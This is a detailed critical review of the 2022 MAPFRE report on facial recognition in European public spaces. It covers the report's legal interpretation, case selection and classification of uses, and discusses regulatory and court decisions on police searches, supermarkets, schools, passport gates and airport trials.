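# Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe: the 2022 MAPFRE report by Theodore Christakis and colleagues

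## What the report is and how it was made

Facial recognition is software that recognises people from their faces. It turns the image of a face into a template, a numerical description of the face's distinctive features, and compares that template with one or more others. The output is the probability of a match. Automated passport gates use facial recognition, a few shops and football clubs have used it to look for banned customers, and some police forces use it to scan crowds for people on a watchlist.

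By 2021 European politicians were arguing over which of these uses to allow. In April of that year the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, which included a partial ban on live identification by the police in public places, and campaigners wanted a much wider ban. Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe*, set out to give the debate a factual basis by establishing who had deployed facial recognition in public places in the EU and the UK, how each system worked, and what regulators and courts had decided about it. They complained that lawmakers were debating new rules without any thorough assessment of how the existing ones had worked. The project's name, MAPFRE, is short for the report's title and has no connection with the Spanish insurer of that name.

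### The authors and their backers

The study comes from the AI-Regulation Chair, a research group on AI law at University Grenoble Alpes in France. Theodore Christakis, a law professor, led the project. The other main authors are Karine Bannelier, the Chair's deputy director, who teaches international law, and Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer, computer scientists from the privacy team at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Four more researchers contributed. Work began in June 2021, and the report covers developments up to April 2022, so it discusses a draft of the AI Act rather than the final law.

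The report had support from MIAI, the Grenoble AI institute to which the Chair belongs, and from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank where Christakis is a senior fellow. Four people reviewed a draft: Peter Fussey, a professor at the University of Essex; Irina Orssich, who headed the AI policy sector in a European Commission department; and Isabelle Hupont-Torres and Emilia Gomez-Gutierrez, who worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Three of the four worked for the Commission, whose draft law the report discusses, and none came from the organisations campaigning for a ban.

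In August 2021, two months into the project, Castelluccia became a member of the CNIL, the French data protection authority (DPA). In a disclaimer printed in all three parts, Christakis and colleagues state that the work started before his nomination, that he did it independently of his activity at the CNIL, and that the views expressed are not necessarily the CNIL's. This is a proper disclosure, but for most of the project one of the four main authors was a member of a regulator whose decisions the study reviews and whose ideas it adopts. Nothing here shows that the study treated the CNIL leniently, but the connection is worth remembering when it praises the CNIL's approach.

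### The catch-all term

That approach comes from the CNIL's 2019 opinion, *Facial recognition*. The CNIL wrote that the "catch-all term" covers uses as different as unlocking a smartphone, opening a bank account and picking out a wanted person in a crowd. These uses raise different problems, particularly over how much control people keep over their data. The CNIL therefore wanted everyone to reason "on a use-by-use basis". It had already done so itself when it allowed face checks at airport borders, under conditions, and refused them for controlling pupils' access to schools.

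Christakis and colleagues took this as their guiding idea. They write that journalists, activists and politicians sometimes treat facial recognition as a "single monolithic bloc", and that a debate on those terms cannot produce well-aimed rules. France's national digital ethics committee, CNPEN, later took the same approach. Its *Ethical issues of facial, posture and behavioural recognition technologies* (2023) builds on the CNIL's opinion, takes no position for or against the technology as a whole, and calls for each use to be analysed beforehand. This endorsement is not entirely independent, because Christakis was a member of the committee in 2022, although he was not in the working group behind CNPEN's opinion.

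The CNIL itself pointed to a weakness in judging uses one at a time. In the same opinion, it warned against a society that changes through "the gradual accumulation of new uses" without anyone having made a conscious political choice. A regulator that approves each gate and each till on its merits could produce that result. *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition*, an earlier methodology paper on the Chair's own website, similarly cautions that case-by-case analysis should not overlook the "systemic" risk of a general reliance on the technology, which some people think justifies a total ban. The MAPFRE questionnaire has no question about this cumulative effect, though Part 3 discusses habituation in connection with an airport lounge.

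The same disagreement leads Christakis and colleagues to criticise earlier studies for mixing facial recognition in public places with quite different things. *The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU*, published by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, included fingerprints in identity cards, the Pegasus spyware and checks on people quarantining at home. The Greens in the European Parliament commissioned two reports on a similar theme, the second of which, from February 2022, extended to online public administration and the issuing of passports. Christakis and colleagues admire the research in a French study directed by Caroline Lequesne Roth, but fault it for applying one label to every case.

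The criticism is fair as a point about evidence, because a legislator cannot learn what happens at a stadium gate from a collection that includes spyware and passports. But the campaigners were asking a different question, as Christakis and colleagues partly concede when they write that studies of mass surveillance "logically conflate" such cases. EDRi had a reason to look at the whole apparatus and not only at face matching. In its *Biometric mass surveillance explainer* (2020), it argued that biometric systems in public places may be combined with the scoring of citizens, profiling and emotion recognition, and that all of these can unduly restrict fundamental rights.

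*Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU Member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), the first of the Greens' two reports, aimed to survey remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance against a database) and to judge which cases could turn into mass surveillance. It also distinguishes between uses. Its technical chapter separates verifying one person's identity from identification, and live use from searches of recorded images.

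### Three legal steps

Two EU laws govern what anyone may do with images of faces. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly in every member state and covers companies and public bodies outside law enforcement. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED) covers the police and prosecutors, and each state has to write it into national law. Neither defines facial recognition. Both define "biometric data", in identical words, as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Christakis and colleagues read this definition, together with the articles on sensitive data, as creating three steps:

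1. A photograph or video of an identifiable person is personal data. Whoever processes it needs a legal basis under the ordinary rules, and must respect principles such as collecting no more than the purpose requires and not keeping it longer than necessary.
2. A template made from that image, which could later serve for matching, is biometric data. This changes less than one would expect, because the law gives biometric data as such no more protection than other personal data.
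3. When someone actually processes the template in order to identify a person uniquely, the special protection of GDPR Article 9 or LED Article 10 begins.

The third step starts from a prohibition, to which the GDPR has ten exceptions. The two that matter most for the cases in the study are the person's explicit consent and a substantial public interest that a law recognises. The data controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, must also show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and in particular that no less intrusive means would suffice.

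A school that holds photographs of its pupils holds personal data. If a supplier computes templates from those photographs for use at an entrance gate, the school also holds biometric data. Article 9 applies when the gate first compares a pupil's face with a template, even though the gate only confirms who the pupil claims to be, because confirming an identity also counts as unique identification.

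During the Covid-19 pandemic, the French company Datakalab supplied the Paris transport operator and the city of Cannes with cameras that counted how many people were wearing masks, without creating templates. The CNIL accepted that the system could not identify anyone and did not process biometric data, but held that the cameras still processed personal data and needed a legal basis.

The three steps are an interpretation, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that others could contest it. The law's wording is awkward because the definition ends with "such as facial images", although on this reading an unprocessed facial image is not biometric data. This is also technically odd, since the raw image usually contains more information about a person than the template does. As a possible explanation, the authors note that the EU's Council of ministers added the phrase about technical processing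 in June 2015, perhaps because governments wanted to keep police and other image databases outside the special protection. The legal scholar Els Kindt, whom they cite, objects that biometric identification depends on such databases and that they carry serious risks of their own.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common guidance, supports this reading in substance. Its January 2020 guidance sets three criteria for the special protection: the nature of the data, the technical means of processing, and the purpose of unique identification. The interpretation is therefore a sound working basis for the cases, although some lawmakers wanted to change the definition during the AI Act negotiations.

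### Scope and questionnaire

The study covers every system that processes faces captured in public spaces, including software that infers age or emotion from a face without comparing it with another. The authors treat this software separately in their classification table. The study excludes ordinary video surveillance, recognition by voice or gait, and purely private or online uses such as unlocking a phone.

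The authors base their definition of "public space" on the draft AI Act, which counts any physical place accessible to the public, whoever owns it. They distinguish three kinds. An open space, such as a street, a railway station or a supermarket, admits anyone without conditions. A restricted space, such as a stadium or a cinema, admits anyone who meets a condition like holding a ticket. A closed space, such as a school, admits only a fixed group. The authors admit that calling a school publicly accessible is debatable, but they include schools because all children have a right to education, and because attempts to use facial recognition in British, Swedish and French schools had produced instructive cases. Two of the seven systems examined in Part 3 were in schools, according to the list in Biometric Update's *‘Consent is not almighty’*, a trade-press summary of that part.

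The study includes the UK, although it had left the EU, because several of the cases began before Brexit and British data protection law still closely followed the GDPR. There was also far more to study in the UK, because British police had used live facial recognition for years, while in the EU the authors found a "de facto moratorium" with rare exceptions.

The researchers applied the same questionnaire to each case so that the cases could be compared, and they print it as an annex to Part 1. It has 22 headings in three parts. The first part covers the facts: who ran the system, who sold it, whether it was a trial or permanent, and, where there was a database, how people got onto it and how they could get off. The second part covers the law, starting with the legal basis and then necessity, proportionality, discrimination and the data protection principles. Under most of these headings,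 the researchers had to record what the controller had promised, whether anyone had challenged it, and whether a regulator or court had taken a position.

The last questions cover safeguards. They cover whether the controller carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, whether anyone tested the system in the field, whether the results were equally accurate across genders and skin colours, and whether anyone measured if the system achieved its ultimate aim, such as less crime. For many systems, the answers do not seem to be public. In Part 3, Christakis and colleagues report a "serious lack of information" on both impact assessments and evaluations of effectiveness, so the questionnaire is a better guide to regulators' views of a system than to its effectiveness.

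### How the authors chose 25 cases

Christakis and colleagues selected 25 of the dozens of European cases they knew of for full analysis and looked at about a dozen others in less detail. They give five criteria: a case should be important and represent a category in their classification; it should allow comparison with similar cases in other countries; there should be enough information about it; a position from a data protection authority (DPA) should be available; and there should be court decisions, evaluation reports or other documents of interest.

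Three of these five criteria concern paperwork, which is sensible for a legal study because it needs regulators' published reasoning to analyse. But the 25 cases cannot show how common any use is, because the authors did not draw them at random or count the deployments from which they chose. The cases probably over-represent disputed systems too, since a regulator often writes an opinion because someone has complained or a controller has doubts, while a system that starts quietly and offends nobody leaves fewer documents. A high share of blocked projects among the cases would therefore not mean that European regulators block most projects. Covert systems are likely to be missing because little about them is publicly documented, and the authors remark on how little information is available about some deployments.

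The uneven geographical spread of the cases is also a problem. The classification table in Part 2, which takes its examples from the selected cases, names twenty of them. Six are French, three are British and three are Italian. The eastern member states appear only through iBorderCtrl, a border project that involved Hungary and Latvia along with Greece. This may partly reflect where facial recognition was in use, but surely also reflects which regulators publish their opinions, since some countries release the documents only after a formal request for access. The team was also based in Grenoble and so well placed to find the French documents.

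### What appeared

The authors planned six parts, to be followed by a volume with the completed questionnaires for all 25 cases.

| Part | Planned subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context, definitions and method | May 2022 |
| 2 | Classification of uses | May 2022 |
| 3 | Authorising entry or payment | May 2022 |
| 4 | Criminal investigations | None found |
| 5 | Large-scale face matching, or live facial recognition | None found |
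| 6 | Face analysis, general conclusions and recommendations | None found |
| Case volume | The 25 selected cases | None found |

On the Chair's *Facial Recognition* topic page, the entry for Part 3 is dated 23 May 2022. The only later entries are separate articles, two from January 2023 and one from June 2025. One of the 2023 entries announces an article by Christakis and Alexandre Lodie, a contributor to MAPFRE, on the use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, the subject planned for Part 4. The article discusses a 2022 decision of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

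## How the report sorts the uses of facial recognition

In Part 2, a short paper built around a classification table, Christakis and colleagues list the uses of facial recognition so that readers can judge each one separately. They sort systems by how the software processes faces and by what the operator wants to achieve.

### Following a pupil through a school gate

The report's technical example is a gate tried out at two high schools in the south of France, in a project that the CNIL stopped. A pupil presents a badge and looks into a camera. In the first phase, pre-processing, a reader takes an identity number from the badge and software prepares the camera image. The facial processing component then compares that image with the face registered under the number, and passes on the number with a 1 for a match or a 0 for a failure. In the last phase, post-processing, the system checks another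 database to see whether the holder of that number may enter.

The last two steps are separate checks. A pupil expelled yesterday would still pass the face check, and the final step would keep the gate shut only if somebody had updated the database. Christakis and colleagues also count the human operators' procedures as part of the application. A risk analysis should therefore cover image quality, the reference database and what staff do with a result. A supplier's accuracy figure covers only the matching software.

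### Three functions and seven applications

The facial processing component can perform three functions. Face verification compares one captured face with one reference face to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Face identification compares a face with a set of faces and returns the closest matches, usually as a list of candidates with probabilities. Face analysis infers characteristics such as age, mood or the presence of a mask, without comparing the face with any other.

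The table combines function with purpose, which gives seven applications. Function alone does not make a usable classification, because operators use the same function for very different purposes. A detective who searches a police file for the face in a photograph is using identification, and so is a police force that scans thousands of people crossing a road. Operators can also use different functions for the same purpose. A venue that wants to admit only authorised people can verify each visitor against an identity card, or it can store everyone's face and identify visitors as they arrive. Only the second method needs a central database of faces.

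| Function | Application | Captured faces | Reference faces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Authorisation with a biometric token | 1 | 1 | Parafe passport gates, France |
| Verification | Authorisation with an ID token | 1 | 1 (in M) | High school gates, France |
| Identification | Individual identification | 1 | M | Police searches of the TAJ, France |
| Identification | Authorisation without a token | 1 | M | School canteen payments, UK |
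| Identification | Surveillance of an open or restricted place | N | M (or 1) | Mercadona supermarkets, Spain |
| Identification | Targeted face tracking | N | 1 (or M) | Berlin Südkreuz station, second phase |
| Analysis | Categorisation or emotion recognition | 1 or N | None | Datakalab mask detection, France |

N stands for everyone present in a place, and M for the number of people in a reference database. The database can cover a planeload of passengers, a watchlist of 1,200 people or a police file of millions. "1 (in M)" means that the operator stores many faces but uses a person's badge to select the one to compare. At a passport gate, by contrast, travellers carry the reference image themselves.

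### One face against a police file

The standard example of individual identification is the face search in the TAJ (*Traitement des antécédents judiciaires*), the French police's criminal-records database. An officer has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a surveillance camera or the internet, and software compares it with the photographs of suspects on file, whether or not they were ever convicted. According to parliamentary reports cited by The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, the database held eight million photographs in 2018, and police ran 375,747 face searches in 2019, more than a thousand a day.

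La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked the Conseil d'État to strike down the provision that permits these searches. The LED allows the police to process biometric data for identification only where this is strictly necessary ("absolute necessity" in the French text), and the group argued that the searches never met that condition. The court rejected the challenge on 26 April 2022. The group's own account, *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition* (2022), reproduces the court's central reasoning that automated comparison can be absolutely necessary for finding offenders, because the file holds several million suspects and officers cannot compare so many images by hand.

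La Quadrature du Net calls this reasoning circular because it uses the size of one surveillance system to justify another. The objection has force, since the court explained why nobody could search a file this large without software, but that doesn't quite show that the police need to search all of it by face. The court left judges and the CNIL to deal with alleged abuses case by case, and the group doubts that a regulator can check a thousand searches a day.

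The CNIL has since found fault with the file itself, in a decision of 17 October 2024 that FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, both members of La Quadrature du Net, describe in *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* (2026). The CNIL found that the authorities had not taken every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate records and had failed to respect people's rights to information, access and erasure. It reprimanded the ministries of justice and the interior and gave them until 31 October 2026 to comply. The decision concerned the database, not the face search, but a person whose record should have been erased remains a possible match in every search.

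The source of the photographs is also disputed. French police photograph and fingerprint suspects and send the photographs to the TAJ. According to EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the way police collect these data in 2026, in a case that began when a man arrested at an unregistered protest refused to be photographed and fingerprinted.

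Officers can now also run these searches from a phone in the street. The tool reached their smartphones in 2025, according to the gendarmerie's newspaper, cited in Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. In a parliamentary question, the MP Édouard Bénard cited an investigation published by the news outlet Disclose on 16 March 2026, which reported a sharp rise in searches outside the legal framework. Another question to the Assemblée nationale quotes the police inspectorate's 2023 report, which described the file as "frequently used" during identity checks on the street. The MPs maintain that the law reserves the file for investigations by specially authorised officers. Defenders in the gendarmerie reply that its use is closely monitored and that identity checks are permitted.

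The table's notation describes a phone search as one face compared against a database, as it does a detective's search using an old photograph. For the person stopped, however, the two have little in common. The officer chooses whom to scan on the spot, and nothing in the notation limits how often that happens.

### What scale does to errors

The table separates one captured face from N because the number of comparisons can differ greatly. If 10,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watchlist of 1,200, the software makes 12 million comparisons (10,000 × 1,200). At a passport gate, it makes one comparison per traveller, or 10,000 for the same number of people.

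Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly declares a match once in every million comparisons of different people. The expected number of false matches is this rate multiplied by the number of such comparisons. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, the street system would produce about 12 false matches. The passport gates would produce 0.01, even if all 10,000 travellers carried a stranger's passport. A false match at the gate lets an impostor through, whereas one in the street sends the police to somebody who has done nothing.

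Wanted people are also rare in a crowd. If five of them were among the 10,000 and the software found four, the police would receive about 16 alerts, of which 12 would be wrong.

Real systems can do much better than this invented rate. The Metropolitan Police in London reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. A force can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match before the system issues an alert, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. The calculation is a reason to ask for both the error rate and the size of the watchlist, but it does not predict the results on any particular street.

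Christakis and colleagues call facial recognition "large scale" when it makes a template of everybody who passes, however many comparisons it runs. The street system does this, so it would be large-scale even if it produced no false matches. They add that deleting the templates of people who do not match, even at once, "changes nothing". A single search of the eight million TAJ photographs starts from one face, so it is not large-scale by this definition, although it involves almost as many comparisons as the whole street example and would return about eight wrong candidates at the same illustrative rate.

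### Supermarkets, a stadium and the police in Cardiff

Mercadona, a Spanish supermarket chain, used such a system in 48 shops for several months. The chain was looking for people convicted of offences in its shops or under restraining orders for attacking its staff, according to *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR for Unlawful Use*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the Spanish regulator's decision. To find them, it captured the face of everyone who came in, including children and employees.

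In July 2021 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, fined Mercadona €3.15 million for its use of facial recognition in stores, then reduced the fine by a fifth to €2.52 million for voluntary payment. The violations listed by Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, include lacking a legal basis, collecting more data than necessary and failing to inform customers. The AEPD also found Mercadona's impact assessment incomplete because it left out the risks to employees, according to the National Law Review. Mercadona removed the system and ended the pilot, according to the OECD's *Mercadona Fined for Unlawful Use of Facial Recognition AI in Stores* (2021).

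The Danish football club Brøndby IF wanted a technically very similar system to compare spectators at its stadium entrances with a list of banned fans. The Danish data protection authority authorised the system in 2019 under a national provision that lets the authority approve the processing of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest.

South Wales Police began using facial recognition to scan crowds in and around Cardiff in 2017. Ed Bridges, a resident whose face the cameras had probably captured twice, sued the force, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that its use of the technology had been unlawful. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, the impact assessment was deficient, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race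 or sex. But the court did not accept that the interference with Bridges's privacy had been disproportionate, so a force that fixed the three defects could start again. By June 2023, British police had resumed their trials without a new legal framework, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*.

One row of the table contains a project that a regulator punished, another that a regulator approved and a third that a court found unlawful for reasons the police could fix. Their shared classification explains why all three were controversial, but readers could not have used it to predict the results, which depended largely on national law. Denmark had a procedure for authorising a private operator, while Mercadona had to find its own justification and failed.

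### Tracking and face analysis

In targeted tracking, the system monitors everybody to follow one person from camera to camera. The main example is a trial by the German federal police at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station, but only its second phase counts as targeted tracking. The first phase, in 2017 and 2018, compared passers-by with photographs of volunteers and was therefore ordinary large-scale matching.

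The trial did not lead to a permanent system. Christakis and colleagues recount in Part 1 that the German government planned in late 2019 to give the federal police a specific legal basis for facial recognition, but the amendment was so controversial that it never took effect. The row's other example is a trial proposed during the Nice Carnival in France. The category describes something the technology can do more than an established European practice, since its only examples are these two trials.

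Datakalab's mask-counting cameras fall under face analysis, and the CNIL held that they did not process biometric data. The operators used them to gather statistics, not to punish people without masks. In a January 2022 draft position on "augmented" cameras, the CNIL added that such systems process personal data even when the operator anonymises or destroys the images almost immediately.

The same row includes iBorderCtrl, a border project whose software looked for signs that travellers were lying. Datakalab's mask counter and this lie detector both work without a reference face, but they have little else in common. An error in the mask count slightly distorts a percentage, while an error about a traveller's honesty affects an individual standing in front of a border guard. The table therefore does not separate the uses of face analysis in the way that Christakis and colleagues demand elsewhere.

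### Live use by the police since 2022

In 2022, Christakis and colleagues found a "de facto moratorium" on live police use of facial recognition in the EU. The main exceptions were a few experiments with people who had consented. The police had to rely on consent, and thus on the GDPR, because they lacked an adequate legal basis under the LED. Christakis and colleagues based the finding of a moratorium on their judgment of the cases, not on a count, but the French evidence fits it. A 2022 Sénat report found that lasting uses in publicly accessible places were "extremely limited" and consisted essentially of the TAJ and the Parafe gates. France later prepared to use automated video analysis at the 2024 Olympics, but not facial recognition.

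In the UK, the police used live facial recognition, and some supermarkets used it to enforce bans. The MAPFRE report notes that the British regulator, the ICO, seems "flexible" compared with its EU counterparts.

The gap has widened since then. In August 2025 the British government announced ten new vans with live facial recognition for seven police forces. Only in December, more than five years after the Court of Appeal's judgment, did it open a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. In January 2026 it promised to raise the number of vans to fifty.

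Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited live identification by the police in public places, apart from listed exceptions that each member state may choose to permit. The informal moratorium has become a legal restriction, but the exceptions offer a legal route to live recognition that had mostly been missing before. Some authorities have begun to use it. In July 2025, the Frankfurt police started live searches in the district around the main station. The absence of national laws held the police back in 2022, but a state that wants live recognition now knows what kind of law it has to pass.

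### Where the categories blur

Christakis and colleagues say that their table does not cover every technique or criterion. They leave out the distinction between live and later analysis, on which the AI Act relies, because they consider scale more significant. Lequesne Roth's *New Surveillance Technologies in Public Spaces* (2021) distinguishes only authentication from identification, and Tracol's *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (2025) divides police use into retrospective and live. Neither division by itself would separate a canteen till that recognises a pupil without a card from a camera that scans a street, since the till and the camera both identify people live.

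The text of Part 2 announces a section on "face clustering", but neither the paper nor the table contains one. The mention may be left over from an earlier draft. In technical usage, clustering usually means sorting images by person without knowing who any of the people are. A shop could use it to recognise returning customers without keeping a list of names or a watchlist. Such a system compares faces, so it falls outside the paper's definition of face analysis. It also has no reference database prepared in advance, so it does not fit the paper's description of identification either.

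The notation also fails to separate two of the rows, surveillance of a place and tracking. Surveillance is "N against M (or 1)", because the police may be looking for a single missing child, and tracking is "N against 1 (or M)", because they may follow several suspects. The two differ only in purpose, and an operator can change the purpose without changing the equipment, for example by using a system that found the child at one camera to follow the child to the next.

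The table classifies uses rather than organisations, so South Wales Police appears in two rows, under individual identification and under surveillance. One force may both search a file for a suspect's face and scan a crowd. Italy is the clearest example of why such uses should be kept apart. Its police acquired a system called SARI, with one component for searching a database with a single photograph and another for live matching. The Italian data protection authority accepted the first in 2018 but objected to the second in 2021, because no law provided a basis for scanning everyone in a public place.

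## Schools, borders and airports: where face checks were allowed or stopped

Part 3 of the study covers face checks that let people through a gate or let them pay. Christakis and colleagues call this the most widespread use of facial recognition in public spaces. They examine seven cases: two in schools, one at the French border, one at a Belgian football stadium and three at airports. Regulators allowed some and stopped others, although the systems did much the same thing. The disputes were about whether people had freely agreed, whether an ordinary check would have worked as well, and who kept the templates.

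### Consent at school

Consent under the GDPR must be explicit, freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. European regulators have long doubted that employees can freely consent to an employer's request, since they may fear the consequences of refusing. The same doubt applies to pupils in schools.

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of face-recognition gates, supplied by Cisco, at one high school in Nice and another in Marseille. About a hundred of the schools' thousand or so pupils were to take part as volunteers, according to Mélenchon's *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, an MP's written question to the interior minister. Pupils, or the parents of those who were minors, would sign a consent form. In October 2019 the CNIL said the system could not lawfully operate, because badges would serve the same purpose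 with less intrusion. AFP reported in *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée* (2019) that the mayor of Nice, Christian Estrosi, protested that both school boards had agreed to the trial.

Four organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, had already challenged the council's decision in court. On 27 February 2020 the Tribunal administratif de Marseille, in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), annulled the launch of the trial on three grounds. The region had exceeded its powers, because head teachers are responsible for supervising pupils. A signed form did not sufficiently guarantee that people under the school's authority had consented freely. The region had also neither argued nor shown that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate.

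The trial never took place, although Part 1 of the report suggests that it did. Christakis and colleagues write there that the systems "were put in place in February 2019", a phrase that also appears in Christakis's *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition* (2020). Part 3 says that the project was never implemented, and the judgment supports this. The region argued that the case had become pointless because it had been unable to run the trial without the CNIL's authorisation. The judges accepted that the trial had not gone ahead, but ruled anyway because the council had never withdrawn its decision. Somebody may still have installed equipment in 2019.

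According to the judgment, the system was to check pupils at the gate and also track the movements of people on the site, including occasional visitors. Part 3 barely discusses this tracking. The consent the region relied on came only from pupils and their parents.

The Swedish authority went further than the Marseille court. A school in Skellefteå had tested cameras that recognised pupils as they entered the classroom, so that teachers did not have to take attendance. In August 2019 the authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000). It concluded that consent could not justify the monitoring at all, because pupils depend on their school for grades, student finance and therefore their later chances of work. The Marseille judges only found the region's safeguards insufficient, which in theory leaves room for a better procedure. Christakis and colleagues discuss the Swedish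 case for comparison but do not count it among the seven, because the cameras did not control access.

In October 2021 North Ayrshire Council in Scotland introduced face payments in nine school canteens, to shorten queues and reduce the risk of Covid infection. The council claimed that 97 per cent of children or parents had consented. This figure does not show whether they were free to refuse, since a family may sign a school's form because objecting is awkward. A spokesperson for the ICO said that organisations should consider a less intrusive approach if it would achieve the same goal, and promised to make inquiries, but the ICO did not publicly call the consent invalid. The council then ended the scheme.

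Part 3 is inconsistent about this case. Christakis and colleagues correctly note in one passage that the ICO did not reject the consent, but in another they include the UK among the countries where school projects were considered illegal because pupils could not validly consent. They also write that the ICO challenged the canteen system as unnecessary and disproportionate, which is stronger than the statement they quote.

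The ICO took a firmer position in January 2023, when it told the council that the canteen system had probably infringed data protection law, though it accepted that schools might be able to use facial recognition lawfully. In July 2024 it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for introducing face payments without first doing an impact assessment. The ICO thus sets conditions for a practice that the CNIL has listed among those "forbidden in our society".

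### Passport gates without consent

France's PARAFE passport gates need no consent under the GDPR because they rely on the exception for substantial public interest. The French internal security code, which governs the gates, describes the system as intended for "voluntary" travellers, who can go to a border guard instead.

PARAFE began in 2007 with fingerprints, which the state kept in a central database. A 2016 decree allowed facial recognition, and the authorities had emptied the fingerprint database by April 2020. The CNIL welcomed the change and considered facial recognition less intrusive than the fingerprint system. The gate stores neither the image it takes nor the passport photograph, so the only lasting copy of the photograph stays with the traveller.

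Christakis and colleagues distinguish a "voluntary" system such as PARAFE from one based on consent. Travellers can decline either, but an operator that relies on consent must be able to prove that each person's agreement was free, informed and explicit. The French state does not have to prove this for PARAFE. In theory, the government could also amend the rules to make the gates compulsory, after consulting the CNIL. It would then have to defend the new system as proportionate without relying on the fact that travellers had a choice.

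Few private operators can use this exception, because they need a law that covers them. The Belgian data protection authority holds that this law must explicitly authorise biometric processing, so a general duty to keep premises or data secure is not enough. Stadiums and airlines have therefore mostly relied on consent.

### When an ordinary check would do

An operator with a valid legal basis must also show that no less intrusive means would work. A strict reading of this requirement would rule out almost every system in Part 3, since a guard can look at a passport and a steward can scan a ticket.

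Regulators have not read the requirement so strictly. The CNIL insisted on it in 2019, but in May 2020 it accepted, when considering airport trials, that a system could meet a specific need "even if it is similar to a need for 'comfort'", provided that passengers consented. The Belgian authority did not oppose a trial by RWDM, a football club in Molenbeek, Brussels, in the 2019–2020 season. Season-ticket holders who volunteered could use a fast lane with facial recognition, while everyone else showed a ticket at another gate. The authority seems to have published no opinion on the trial, so this is only weak evidence that it approved.

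The "less intrusive means" test alone did not produce the different results for the airport and the school, since a boarding pass can replace a face check just as well as a school badge can. The cases differed because the airport passengers were mostly adults who did not depend on the operator, while the CNIL explicitly cited the special protection of children in the school case.

The Belgian authority suggests weighing how large the benefit and the harm are, and how many people experience each. Its example is a shoe shop in the Netherlands that made staff use their fingerprints to operate the tills. An Amsterdam court rejected the practice in 2019, and the authority considers that the practice harmed all the employees to benefit one owner. At a nuclear power station, by contrast, a biometric check on relatively few employees protects the whole population.

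Experts also disagree about how much security a biometric check adds. The Belgian authority called it a strong form of authentication in 2008. In 2020 Spain's AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, said that biometrics alone are weak and that a card combined with a password is strong. Fifteen researchers objected that people can give someone else their card or password, but not their face.

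Consent also requires a real alternative, and French institutions have disagreed about what counts as one. ALICEM, a government phone app that was later abandoned, created a digital identity by comparing a selfie and a live video with the photograph in a passport or residence permit. The CNIL held in 2018 that users did not consent freely, because the app offered no other way to create that identity. The Conseil d'État rejected this in 2020, because people could reach the same online services without the app.

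### One ID and three airport systems

The airport systems follow One ID, a plan by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. Passengers prove their identity once, early in the journey, and cameras at later checkpoints recognise their faces. Passengers would no longer have to show a passport and boarding pass repeatedly, and airlines would save on staff and space. IATA expects a digital identity to eventually replace the physical passport.

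Cameras in this model compare each face with a database of enrolled passengers. If an airport deletes the database after every flight, travellers have to enrol again for the next one. IATA therefore wants enrolment to last for several trips where possible, with the template stored in the cloud, on a phone or on another token. It argues that the risk is limited because a stolen template would be extremely difficult to turn back into a photograph. But regulators also worry that somebody could use a stolen template to link databases or get into other systems, and people cannot change their faces the way they can change a password.

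| System | Where the faces were stored | How long | Regulator's response by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA, Lyon | Server at the airport | Until take-off | CNIL accepted a limited trial |
| Aena pilots, Spain | Aena's database | Up to the length of the trial | None known |
| Star Alliance Biometrics, Germany and Austria | Central cloud | Across future trips | None published |

MONA, a trial at Lyon's Saint-Exupéry airport, let volunteers use facial recognition at check-in, bag drop, security and boarding. The camera switched on only after the passenger accepted. The system deleted the passenger's face template when the plane took off, the airline cancelled the flight or the passenger asked. The CNIL accepted this central storage because it was local, brief and experimental. It told the airport that a permanent system could not keep biometric data in a central database in this way and would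 have to let passengers control their data.

The CNIL also rejected the use of MONA at the entrance to a passenger lounge, even for people who consented. It saw no comparable need to manage crowds there and thought automatic kiosks would be enough. It added that face checks at every stage, including optional ones, would make passengers' movements easier to trace and accustom people to the technology. This is one of the few decisions in the study where a small use was rejected partly because of the cumulative effect of such uses.

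Aena, the Spanish airport operator, tested facial recognition in Menorca with Air Europa from March 2019, at Madrid-Barajas with Iberia from November 2019, and in Barcelona with Vueling from December 2021. In Menorca, it deleted passengers' data after boarding unless they agreed to let it keep the data for the rest of the trial. In Madrid, registration generally lasted a year, and passengers who wanted to withdraw earlier had to email Aena a copy of their identity document and a recent photograph.

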